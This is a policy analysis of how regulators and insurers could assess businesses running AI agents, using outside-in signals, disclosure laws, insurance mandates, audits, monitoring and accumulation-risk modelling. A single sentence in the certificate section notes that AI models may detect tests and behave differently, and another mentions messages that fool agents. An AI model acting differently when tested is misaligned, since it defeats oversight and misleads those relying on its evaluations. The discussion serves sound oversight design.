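Outside-in signals could help a regulator decide whether to inspect a business, make it disclose facts, stop it from using an agent, or make it buy insurance at a price the insurer sets, just as they could help an insurer decide whether to refuse a customer or charge more. How accurate a signal must be for each decision depends on whether flagging a safe business or missing a risky one does more damage.

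| Use of the signal | The costlier mistake | How accurate the signal must be |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to inspect | Missing a dangerous agent, since a wasted visit is cheap | Better than choosing at random |
| Requiring disclosure | Leaving a business out, since that leaves a gap in the loss records | Hardly accurate at all, since a rule can cover every business above a certain size |
| Deciding who may deploy an agent | Usually stopping a harmless agent, but allowing a dangerous one if the possible harm is very large | Very accurate in most cases |
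| Requiring insurance | Refusing a careful business, which then has to switch off its agent | Right on average for each price group, and much better if insurers can refuse applicants |

### Why a weak signal can guide an inspector

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 retailers run their refund agents dangerously, with no cap on refunds and nobody checking large ones. An outside-in signal flags 200 retailers, including 20 of those 50. The signal is poor because it misses more than half of the dangerous retailers, and 90% of the retailers it flags are harmless.

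The flag still helps an inspector who has time for 100 visits. Random visits would find about five dangerous retailers, while visits to flagged retailers would find about ten. But if the regulator banned every flagged retailer from using an agent, it would stop 180 harmless agents and leave 30 dangerous ones running.

Now add some costs. A visit costs the inspector and the retailer $2,000 between them, finding a dangerous agent prevents $50,000 of losses, and a wrongful ban costs a retailer $40,000. If p is the chance that a retailer is dangerous, a visit is worthwhile when

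p × $50,000 > $2,000, so p > 4%

and a ban is worthwhile when

p × $50,000 > (1 − p) × $40,000, so p > 44%

Flagged retailers, at 10%, are well above the threshold for an inspection but far below the threshold for a ban. Unflagged retailers, at 3.75%, are just below the threshold for an inspection. Inspecting all 200 flagged retailers would cost $400,000 and prevent $1 million of losses. Banning them would prevent the same losses but cost the harmless ones $7.2 million.

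The threshold for a ban falls as the possible harm grows. If stopping a dangerous agent prevented $10 million of losses, a ban would be worthwhile even if the probability that the agent was dangerous were only 0.4%. Even the unflagged retailers are above that threshold, so the signal would no longer affect the regulator's decision. The regulator would do better to ask every applicant for inside evidence before deployment.

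An inspector should also make some visits at random. If 20 of the 100 visits were random, the inspector would find about nine dangerous retailers instead of ten. But the regulator would gradually learn how many dangerous retailers the signal misses, which it can't learn by visiting only flagged ones.

### What the law already makes visible

A law can turn inside evidence into an outside-in signal by requiring companies to publish it. So far, the main AI laws require this of developers of the largest models and for certain sensitive uses, but much less of ordinary deployers.

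The EU AI Act requires developers to design chat agents so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. An outsider can therefore learn that a retailer has an agent, but not what the agent is allowed to do. The Act has much stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their developers must register them in a public database, keep technical documentation for the authorities and report serious incidents. Private businesses that use such a system must keep its logs for at least six months, but they generally don't have to register, so an insurer can't use the database to find out which retailers screen applicants with AI. As Trout and colleagues note, much of the incident data will go only to regulators.

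These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. An ordinary refund agent isn't on the high-risk list.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report their safeguards and the risks of their technology. It also protects whistleblowers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion of damage. Because the penalty would be less than 0.1% of the damage, the law is mainly useful for the information it produces. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims and requires large developers to report safety incidents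 within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers.

Both state laws give an underwriter information about the laboratory behind the refund agent, which hundreds of other retailers probably use too, but none about the retailer's refund cap. A disclosure rule for deployers could fill part of this gap if it required them to report the number of requests an agent handled as well as its incidents. Without that number, underwriters couldn't calculate an incident rate, as they can't from existing incident lists.

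### What the insurance blueprint asks of government

Trout and colleagues want governments to require more disclosure, though they think the main problem is that insurers don't cooperate. Loss data, technical standards and clear policy wording would help every insurer, so each has a reason to let the others pay for them. They blame this lack of cooperation for the small size of cyber insurance, which covers only 1% to 10% of the economy's cyber losses.

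Their remedy has eight parts: incident data, research on accumulation risk, standards, contract wording, evaluation of applicants, pricing, monitoring, and incident and claims handling. The parts depend on one another. For example, an insurer might exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. If the refund agent invented a returns policy, the insurer would need logs to show whether the model or the retailer's instructions had caused the mistake. Those logs would exist only if a standard or an underwriter had required them beforehand.

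Most of these tasks fall to the industry, but Trout and colleagues also ask governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on US rules for listed companies that suffer cyberattacks. They want insurers to report how many AI policies they have sold, along with the premiums and loss ratios, and want regulators to set a deadline for policies to mention AI explicitly. They also suggest that governments recognise good private standards in official guidance or procurement, but they do not ask for compulsory insurance.

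These requests would produce better information about the whole market than about any one deployer. For instance, loss ratios could show that AI policies are priced too low, but not which retailers are careless. To tell retailers apart, the blueprint relies on audits, tests and usage data, nearly all of which come from inside the company. It also describes a possible composite score for agents, like the one insurers use to rate how well American towns can fight fires. The fire score runs from 0 to 105.5 and depends on factors such as equipment, training and water supply, most of which assessors couldn't observe from outside.

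Some people in the industry call the paper's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Insurers, brokers and staff of AIUC did help write the paper, and AIUC sells cover for agents and a standard that a government might recognise. Their commercial interest is a good reason to examine the request about private standards closely. It is a much weaker objection to incident reporting, which critics of regulation by insurance also want.

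### Whether insurance makes anyone safer

The best-developed criticism is *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. It argues that because companies facing liability buy insurance against it, their premiums largely determine whether spending on safety saves them money. But insurers have little loss data, that data goes out of date, and few insurers employ people who can judge an AI system. An insurer that asks for a thorough examination may also lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't. So insurers will price by revenue and sector, as most cyber insurers do, and companies will learn that spending on safety doesn't lower their premiums.

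In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market, because it expected insurers to find the best defences and reward companies for using them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks, because the lawyers they supplied didn't always want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place. Congress waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents.

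Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even crude prices can restrain risky activity. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations, it has to pay now for some of the damage it might cause later, so it will expand more cautiously. Insurers can also demand precautions without pricing them, as they did with multi-factor authentication. They can test a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Trout did the underlying research before joining AIUC.

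The argument about activity depends on what the insurer measures. A retailer whose $1,200 premium is based on revenue will pay the same after its agent takes on ten times as many refund requests. If the insurer instead charged 2.4 cents per request, the retailer would pay $1,200 for 50,000 requests and $12,000 for 500,000. Trout's mechanism would then work, but the insurer would need usage data from inside the company or its suppliers.

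The evidence on pricing from cyber insurance mostly supports Schwarcz and Wolff. In Dingchen Ning's study of a large American broker's records, outside security scores had no meaningful effect on small firms' premiums. Multi-factor authentication is a better example for Trout because insurers did spread it, but it had the weakest effect of any control in Marsh McLennan's comparison of questionnaires with claims. Low loss ratios, which Trout also cites, show only that cyber insurers charge enough to cover their claims.

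Trout has a better reply to Schwarcz and Wolff's preferred alternative, which is for regulators to set rules in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that a government agency would also struggle to assess AI companies, because nearly all the expertise is in the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties, but answer that regulators can at least compel companies to report, and a regulator also doesn't lose customers by asking hard questions. Both sides support reporting duties, so a government could start with those without first deciding who is right about prices.

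### Compulsory insurance

Trout also makes the most detailed proposal for compulsory AI insurance, comparing two designs. The broad design would require many developers and deployers to carry around $100 million of cover, with many exclusions allowed. Trout expects this to do little good because insurers would compete on price and wait for losses before studying the risk, while the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

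The narrow design would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and couldn't buy it from a subsidiary. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few insurers might cover several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. On a $300 million policy, that is $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical cyber rates. Probably no insurer would sell cover above about $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to offer cover jointly.

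Outside-in signals are of little use in the narrow design, because an insurer with only a handful of customers can afford to send engineers to each one. If thousands of retailers had to be insured, insurers would have to rely on cheaper evidence, and their judgment would matter much more. At present, a retailer whose application fails can run its agent uninsured. Under a mandate it would have to switch the agent off, so a refusal to insure would amount to a ban, and the signal behind the refusal would have to be accurate enough to justify one. US states with compulsory car insurance deal with this problem by assigning rejected drivers to an insurer or a shared pool.

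A weaker version of this already exists. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. It argues that many businesses can't take on activities they can't insure. This argument probably overstates the effect on small retailers, which may not know that their policies exclude AI.

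Requiring retailers to buy this cover would keep careful ones in the pool and so prevent adverse selection. But if the insurer couldn't identify them, they would still pay the flat $1,200 for $400 of expected claims. It's also not obvious why the law should require this cover, since a retailer loses its own money when the agent refunds too much and so already has a reason to be careful. The case for compulsion is stronger when the agent harms other people, for example by leaking customers' addresses.

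For those harms, much depends on who is legally responsible. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) criticises a California working group's draft report for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose, and argues that insurance probably won't do that unless the law also holds the companies liable. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Geistfeld (2026), however, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that, once insurance is taken into account, holding businesses strictly liable could hurt the people the rule should protect. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to supply AI cover as it has for earlier kinds of liability.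 If they are right, a government has less reason to force insurers to offer cover for ordinary harms.

### What happened with credit ratings

A regulator that lacks the staff to assess deployers might write a private company's score into its rules. American financial regulators did this with credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. In the 1930s they told banks not to hold bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using a few recognised firms' ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. By then these firms were charging the borrowers they rated.

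A good rating was therefore worth money to a borrower even if investors doubted it, because it determined who could hold the bond and how much capital they needed. Borrowers could also choose the firm that offered the best rating. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to replace their references to credit ratings with other measures of creditworthiness.

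A rule that let only retailers with a certain score deploy agents would create the same incentives. Security-rating firms already give the same company different scores, so a retailer with a bad score could look for a firm that gives it a better one. Even Trout's narrow mandate depends on a private score, since it would admit only insurers rated highly by a firm such as AM Best, which charges the insurers it rates.

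Private assessment can also work. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to deal with electrical fires, and North American electrical codes now require certain products to be certified by UL or another approved body. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the current when a wire starts to spark, and the US code required these devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical faults fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements probably contributed.

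UL charges the manufacturers whose products it tests, so payment by the assessed company can't fully explain what happened with credit ratings. What is being assessed also matters. Anyone with a laboratory can repeat a test on a circuit breaker, and the breaker in the shop is the same as the one UL tested. A credit rating, by contrast, forecasts rare losses that may all occur in the same year. An agent is somewhere in between, because an assessor can repeat a test of its refund cap but can't easily test how it will respond to a fraud nobody has invented yet.

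This matters for a proposal that Trout and colleagues describe, in which governments would license private bodies to write standards for AI products and audit products against them. If a product passed, its developer or deployer would be legally presumed to have taken proper care. The government could revoke a lax auditor's licence, but it would first have to detect that the auditor was lax. Trout and colleagues warn that the law could lock in a standard that is outdated, easy to game or unrelated to risk. They also oppose giving certified companies blanket immunity.

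It would help if the regulator, not the deployer, chose and paid the auditor. The NAIC did something similar after the financial crisis when it hired the investment firm Pimco to estimate the losses on each mortgage security owned by insurers. Regulators used those estimates in place of credit ratings.

### How a deployer could challenge its score

A retailer can't correct a score that it doesn't know about. Under US law, a lender or insurer that turns down an individual because of a credit report must tell them, and the company that compiled the report usually has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. Businesses have no such general rights over security ratings, although Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and other firms accepted voluntary principles in 2017 that include a way to dispute and correct a score.

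A regulator that relied on scores for agents would also need to guarantee that the retailer receives the observations behind its score, including the internet address, the date and what the scanner found. The retailer could then show that the faulty server belonged to another customer of its hosting company. A rating firm could provide these observations without publishing its whole formula, but a regulator that wanted to forbid a deployment would have to explain the formula too, because a court could hardly review the decision without it.

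A correct observation can lead to a wrong risk score. For example, a retailer might expose an old server that has no connection to its refund agent, while its payment company rejects every refund above $50. The retailer needs a way to submit this inside evidence to someone other than the firm that produced the score, since that firm has a reason to defend its work. If the retailer's challenge succeeds, the firm should send the corrected score to every insurer and regulator that received the old one.

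The procedure should depend on what is at stake. A retailer that the regulator has only chosen for a visit doesn't need a hearing, because the visit will clear it. A retailer that could lose its agent should get a hearing first, unless the agent is currently causing serious harm. Under compulsory insurance, a retailer also needs somewhere to appeal when every insurer relies on the same mistaken score.

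Appeals will correct only some of the mistakes. A small retailer may pay an extra $200 a year because a challenge would take a day of the owner's time, and no retailer will appeal a score that is too good. In this system, only the inspector's random visits would reveal the errors that go unappealed.

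## How signals lose accuracy once money depends on them

Insurers have rarely used security ratings to set prices directly, so the claims studies mostly show how well a rating predicts losses when a company gains little by improving it. If a good score cut the premium by a lot, companies would have more reason to raise the score without improving their security. Attackers and AI agents also change, so a signal can stop predicting losses even if nobody tries to game it.

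### A better score with the same risk

Suppose an insurer offers retailers with refund agents a discount for a clean scan of their web servers. A retailer could earn it by keeping its servers up to date all year. It could also switch off a neglected server for the week of the scan and turn it back on afterwards. Both improve the scan result, but only the first is a sign of a careful retailer.

A simple model shows what happens as the discount grows:

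score = care + appearance

Care is how carefully the retailer runs its business, measured in points. Appearance is the points it adds through cosmetic work. Each extra cosmetic point costs more than the last, because the retailer does the easy work first. Let the cost of adding a points be a² / 2k, where k is larger for retailers that find cosmetic work easy. If each point saves w dollars of premium, a retailer adds points until the next one costs as much as it saves, which happens at

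a = w × k

If k is unrelated to care, the correlation between score and care is

r = σ_c / √(σ_c² + w²σ_k²)

where σ_c and σ_k are the standard deviations of care and k, which measure how much retailers differ. A higher reward w makes r smaller. The table assumes that σ_c is 10, σ_k is 0.5, and both care and k follow a bell curve. As in the earlier example, the careful half of retailers claim at a rate of 1% and the careless half at 3%.

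| Premium saved per point | Correlation between score and care | Retailers sorted into the right half | Relative risk between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.00 | 100% | 3.0 |
| $10 | 0.89 | 85% | 2.1 |
| $20 | 0.71 | 75% | 1.7 |
| $40 | 0.45 | 65% | 1.3 |

Cosmetic work makes the score less accurate because some retailers find it easier than others. If they all found it equally easy, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would not change. The score would lose accuracy faster if careless retailers were better at cosmetic work, and with a large enough reward the worst retailers could have the best scores.

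A discount may also lead some retailers to take more care, a benefit the model leaves out. The insurer could then receive fewer claims even as its scores become worse at predicting who will make them.

Clear cases of companies gaming a security rating are hard to find, partly because successful gaming looks like good security. Companies do have the opportunity, because software can already estimate how many points each repair would add to a rating. This lets a company choose repairs by their effect on the score instead of their effect on the risk. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 1,300 security leaders, 54% of whom said their organisation leaves serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes. The survey's sponsor sells software components that it promotes as a remedy, and the answers don't show that anyone chose which flaws to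 leave based on whether a scan could detect them.

The records insurers would use to check a rating may also be open to manipulation. Gallagher Re warns of this for the cyber incident reports that US-listed companies must file, and adds that even attackers may exploit the reporting rules.

Volkswagen gamed emissions certification by installing software in its diesel cars that detected official tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. The cars passed for years, until US regulators exposed the scheme in 2015.

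### Attackers change their methods

Botnet data added nothing to Gallagher Re's predictions in 2023. The firm suggested that the data might have been valuable for claims from 2016 and 2017, when criminals used botnets more often in damaging attacks. It didn't test those years, so the decline is a reasonable guess.

The evidence on open ports is a little better, because Gallagher Re ran similar models two years apart. Between 2022 and 2024, open ports became less important for predicting claims and the security of mobile apps became more important, possibly because more people were working from home. But the change was modest, and open ports still ranked above mobile apps in the later study. For ransomware, they ranked second, behind patching cadence. The later model also included new signals, such as a company's number of internet addresses, so some of the shift may come from changes in the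 model rather than in what attackers did.

Patching speed can also become less informative when a software vendor forces the update. Coalition's *WP2Shell Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that criminals began exploiting two WordPress flaws in July 2026 and that WordPress forced an update onto affected sites. Where the forced update worked, careless owners' sites received the fix as quickly as careful owners' sites, so a fast patch made a site safer but gave an insurer little information about its owner.

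### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server without logging in. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers noticed them in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so they stayed in place until the security firm Calif built working attacks with the help of AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

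Before the fixes came out, a company with a perfect patching record was as vulnerable as any other. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first known exploitation attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Attempts surged within hours of the fixes' release and soon ran into the millions, according to Howard (2026) in *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*.

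Whether patching speed still captures the risk depends on when attackers can actually break in. Take three companies that install the fix 2, 30 and 87 days after its release. The slowest matches a figure in Hinton (2026), in *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*: the median company rated by Moody's takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The days on which each company is exposed to a working attack are then:

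| When attackers have a working attack | Patched after 2 days | After 30 days | After 87 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| From four days before the fix | 6 | 34 | 91 |
| From three weeks after the fix | 0 | 9 | 66 |
| Only in the four days before the fix | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Patching speed separates the companies well in the first two rows and not at all in the third.

So far the second row seems closest to what happened. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, says crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but gaining control of one takes weeks or months. Attackers have to get past a common defence that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory, and an attack built for one version of PHP fails on the next. Henriques expects claims to come some weeks after the break-ins. But AI may shorten the delay. Hinton also reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz used it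 to finish in a week an attack that would once have taken a top team months. If criminals can do the same, an insurer will need to measure patching times in days, because a monthly average would hide important differences.

CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, expects patching speed to become "a stronger underwriting signal". That is plausible for companies that can patch, but only about a third of identifiable PHP installations run versions that the official fixes cover. For the rest, an insurer might learn more by asking whether the company still uses unsupported software. Some products also contain PHP that customers can't patch themselves, so how quickly it gets patched depends on the supplier.

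A quick patch can also come too late without anyone noticing. The flaws can leak passwords from a server's memory, and a password stolen on the first day still works after the company installs the fix. In *Attackers Are Logging In, Bitdefender Says* (Hinton, 2026), the security firm Bitdefender argues that outside scans show only part of the risk because attackers increasingly use stolen logins. Bitdefender sells a tool that looks for weak spots inside a network, but the point holds for any scan that doesn't show who is logging in.

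Insurers had received few claims by early November, and in December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Once claims have had time to arrive, insurers could compare them with each company's patching speed before and after 21 October. That would test the signal much better than counting attack attempts.

### When the agent changes after its certificate

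An AI agent can change overnight while the certificate on the website stays the same. The software company might move the refund agent to a new model, or the retailer might add a payment tool or tell the agent to grant refunds in doubtful cases.

Under AIUC-1's quarterly tests, if changes come at random times, with n changes per quarter on average, the share of the time that the retailer is still running the version that passed the last test is

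(1 − e⁻ⁿ) / n

| Changes per year | Share of the time the tested version is running |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 12 | 32% |
| 52 | 8% |

Most changes are harmless, but an insurer can't tell from the certificate which ones are. Suppose the instruction to refund when in doubt raises the share of wrongly granted requests from 0.2% to 1%. The next quarterly test is about six and a half weeks away on average. In that time, a retailer with 50,000 requests a year handles about 6,250, and the agent wrongly grants 50 more than it would have before the change. At $40 each, these cost $2,000.

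Continuous monitoring would find the problem sooner. A log of the agent's settings would show the new instruction the same day. Even without that log, someone who checked the refunds would find about ten mistakes in the first week instead of two. The benefit is larger for fraud. If the system paused the agent after 20 unusually large refunds, the camera shop with no cap would lose $100,000 instead of $1 million.

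Monitoring has drawbacks that a quarterly test avoids. The insurer needs permanent access to the retailer's logs, and someone has to decide which refunds were wrong. A busy sale could trigger the alarm and stop legitimate refunds. Email warnings may achieve little, since most policyholders don't respond to them.

Quarterly tests can include frauds that no customer has attempted yet, while monitoring shows only what has already happened. An insurer could combine the two by monitoring the agent's settings and requiring a new test whenever its model, tools or instructions change. For a retailer that changes one of these every week, that would mean 52 tests a year instead of four, so the insurer would probably have to limit full tests to changes that affect payments or permissions.

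A schedule of rechecks also works only if someone follows it. In 2014 TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly rechecks.

AI models may also detect a test and behave differently, so a good result in an outside test is weaker evidence of how an agent will treat real customers.

### What it costs to keep a signal accurate

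One remedy is to use signals that are expensive for a careless company to fake. If a good score saves $800 of premium, and earning it costs a careful retailer $100 and a careless one $1,000, only the careful retailer saves money by earning it. Gallagher Re's 2024 model used one such signal, a company's worst patching score over twelve months. A company can improve its patching just before it applies for cover, but it can't easily remove a bad month from the past year. However, new companies have no such history, and careful retailers have to pay to prove they are careful. For 500 of them, this would cost $50,000 a year, even if it prevented no losses.

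Unannounced checks make temporary improvements riskier. A retailer that gains g by faking a good score, and faces a probability p of a check that would expose it, will expect to lose money only if the penalty F satisfies

F > g / p

With a gain of $800 and a 5% chance of a check, the penalty has to exceed $16,000, more than 13 times the $1,200 premium. A court might not enforce that, and a mistaken finding could ruin a small shop. If the insurer checked a quarter of its customers, a penalty of just over $3,200 would be enough. At $500 per check, the average cost of checking would rise from $25 to $125 per retailer. The policy would also have to allow the insurer to make surprise visits or test the agent.

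Rating firms can hide the weights in their formulas so that companies don't know which cosmetic repairs would raise their scores most. But this also keeps careful companies from knowing which real repairs matter, and makes it harder for a company to challenge its score. The secrecy also weakens as companies notice which repairs raised their scores.

An insurer could rely less on signals and tie what a retailer pays to its claims. For example, it might return $100 of the premium to every retailer that goes a year without a claim. A retailer couldn't get this refund by gaming a scan, but most careless retailers would get it by luck. On average, 485 of the 500 careless retailers would receive it, compared with 495 of the 500 careful ones. Some retailers would also leave small losses unreported to protect their refund. A higher deductible gives retailers a stronger incentive to prevent losses,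 but it leaves them with more of the losses they wanted to insure.

Frequent refitting, which means re-estimating the formula on recent claims, deals with changes in both attackers' methods and companies' tricks. Its main drawback is noise. Gallagher Re warned that false patterns could appear even in its large 2024 dataset, especially for particular types of claim. Suppose an insurer tests 22 risk factors every quarter and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. Even if none of the factors predicted claims, about one per quarter would appear to, and some customers' premiums would change for no good reason. The newest data is also the least complete, because claims develop slowly.

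The insurer could limit this by updating some parts of its formula more often than others. It could adjust its overall price level often, since that requires only the total cost of claims. It would change the list of signals only when a new signal had also predicted claims from a later period than the one in which the insurer found it.

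## Losses shared by many users of the same model

Even if a rating firm could grade every refund agent perfectly, the grades would show only how likely each retailer is to claim. They would leave out accumulation risk, the chance that many retailers claim together. For example, the software company that supplies the agent might move it to a new model that misreads returns policies. Careful and careless retailers alike would start to overpay their customers, and an insurer could face claims from hundreds of them in the same week. A fraudster who found a message that fools the agent at one shop could also try it at all the others.

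*AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, lists several possible causes of shared losses: an outage at a model provider, a flawed model version, a poisoned data source that many systems share, and a bug in code that AI assistants have spread widely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), adds government action that takes a model off the market.

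In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it yet. The same order against a model that had been on the market for a year could have stopped thousands of agents, however well their owners ran them.

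### What a small correlation costs

One retailer's losses are unpredictable, but across thousands of retailers good and bad luck mostly cancel out. How well they cancel depends on the correlation r between any two retailers' losses, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For N equal policies, the variance of the average loss is

s²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

where s is the standard deviation of one policy's loss. With 10,000 policies and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average is s/100. With a correlation of only 0.01, it is

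s × √(0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ s/10

or about ten times as large. Selling more policies barely helps, because only the first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows. With a million policies, the standard deviation would still be about s/10.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between customers' claims can allow for a year of very large losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 retailers with an average claim rate of 2% and claims of $40,000 each, as in the earlier examples. The correlation would be 0.01 if 1.86% of retailers claimed in an ordinary year, but a shared fault raised this to 15.9% once a century. Suppose also that the insurer holds enough capital to survive a one-in-100 year, its investors want a 10% return on that capital, and its expenses are $300 per policy.

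| | Independent claims | Shared fault once a century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $800 | $800 |
| Total losses in a one-in-100 year | $9.3 million | $64 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected losses | $1.3 million | $56 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per policy | $13 | $560 |
| Premium | $1,110 | $1,660 |

The shared fault raises the premium by about half, although the expected loss is the same.

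Nobody knows the correlation for AI agents, and insurers can't estimate it from ordinary claims records. In 99 years out of 100, an insurer exposed to the shared fault would see about 186 claims instead of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It might therefore charge $1,110 for decades without realizing that the price was wrong.

Insurers normally pass part of such a risk to reinsurers. But if customers of many insurers use the same few models, the losses add up again at the reinsurer. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes this concern.

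### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed repeatedly. According to Gallagher Re, the outage affected nearly 60% of Fortune 500 companies, and airlines cancelled 4.6% of the flights scheduled worldwide that day. The affected companies had installed Falcon to protect themselves, so grading each company's security would have given little warning.

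The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses at $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube estimated them at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Most of the damage was uninsured. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported. It estimated their insured losses, excluding Microsoft's, at $540 million to $1.08 billion, or 10% to 20% of the total.

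Cyber insurers could afford the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter put their yearly premiums at $15.8 billion, according to Carrier Management, so a $1 billion loss would have been about 6% of that. CyberCube said the losses were far below those that leading insurers hold capital against, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024).

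The outage is therefore some evidence that insurers can survive a shared failure, but the circumstances were favourable. Insurance Journal's *Guy Carpenter* (2024) reports that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance and a quick fix limited the losses. According to CFO Dive, Guy Carpenter thought a ransomware attack through equally common software could have cost $600 million to $2 billion. People also notice a crashed computer at once, whereas a refund agent that overpays by a few dollars can go unnoticed for weeks.

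Outside-in data helped insurers after the outage. Scanning firms collect single point of failure data, which records the outside software and services that each company depends on. Gallagher Re had already combined this data with its records of insured companies, and within 24 hours it could tell its clients which industries depended most on CrowdStrike. Technology companies relied on it most, followed by transport and logistics, which includes airlines. An insurer could use the same data before an outage to limit how much cover it sells to companies that share a supplier.

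The data are a better measure of dependence than of damage. The outage hit healthcare, among other industries, yet healthcare ranked in the lower half of Gallagher Re's list. A hospital may lose more from one crashed computer than a software company loses from ten. Gallagher Re, which sells the tool behind the analysis, also warns that vendors collect dependency data in different ways and reach inconsistent results.

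### Seeing which model a business depends on

Some dependence on AI providers is visible in the same way. A company that wants to manage its employees' ChatGPT accounts has to prove to OpenAI that it owns its web domain by adding a short text to the domain's records, which anyone can look up.

Bloomberry (2025), which sells data on companies' technology, used such traces to study 76,084 companies with at least 500 employees. It could detect ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and found that about 6% of the companies had deployed at least one of them by October 2025. Nearly 49% of Claude's customers also paid for ChatGPT, while 6.5% of ChatGPT's customers also paid for Claude. These percentages imply that ChatGPT had about 7.5 times as many customers as Claude.

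Other measurements give very different results. *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race*, an eWeek article, reports a survey of 100 executives at very large companies by the venture capital firm a16z. In it, 78% used OpenAI's models in their live systems and 44% used Anthropic's, a ratio of less than two to one. VentureBeat reported that by May 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among US businesses in data from the payments company Ramp. The methods partly explain the differences, because domain records mostly reveal staff accounts while the survey asked about live systems. But the market also changes quickly, and an insurer that relied on the October 2025 records might have limited its exposure to OpenAI and ignored Anthropic.

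Domain records also miss a lot of AI use. Bloomberry could not detect Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. The retailer's records would not reveal its refund agent either, because the agent runs on the software company's account with the AI laboratory. Laux and colleagues point out that even when a scan establishes that a company uses Claude, it can't easily determine what for.

Tools that identify a model from its replies could fill part of this gap. They sort retailers into a few large groups, which are too coarse for pricing each retailer but useful for assessing accumulation risk, because they show how many retailers could suffer losses together. The insurer can tolerate some errors because it needs a reasonable total for each provider more than a correct label for each retailer.

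Asking the software company would often be easier, because it knows which model its agent runs on and which retailers use it. One answer could cover hundreds of policies, though the insurer would have to ask again whenever the company changed models.

### Whether a second provider helps

If dependence on one model is the problem, an insurer could spread its policies across customers of several providers. The benefit depends on how independently the providers fail. This table extends the earlier example of 10,000 policies, with a correlation of 0.01 between customers of the same provider:

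| Customers' providers | Correlation across providers | Standard deviation of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All use one | None to count | 0.100s |
| Split equally among three | 0 | 0.059s |
| Split equally among three | 0.005 | 0.082s |

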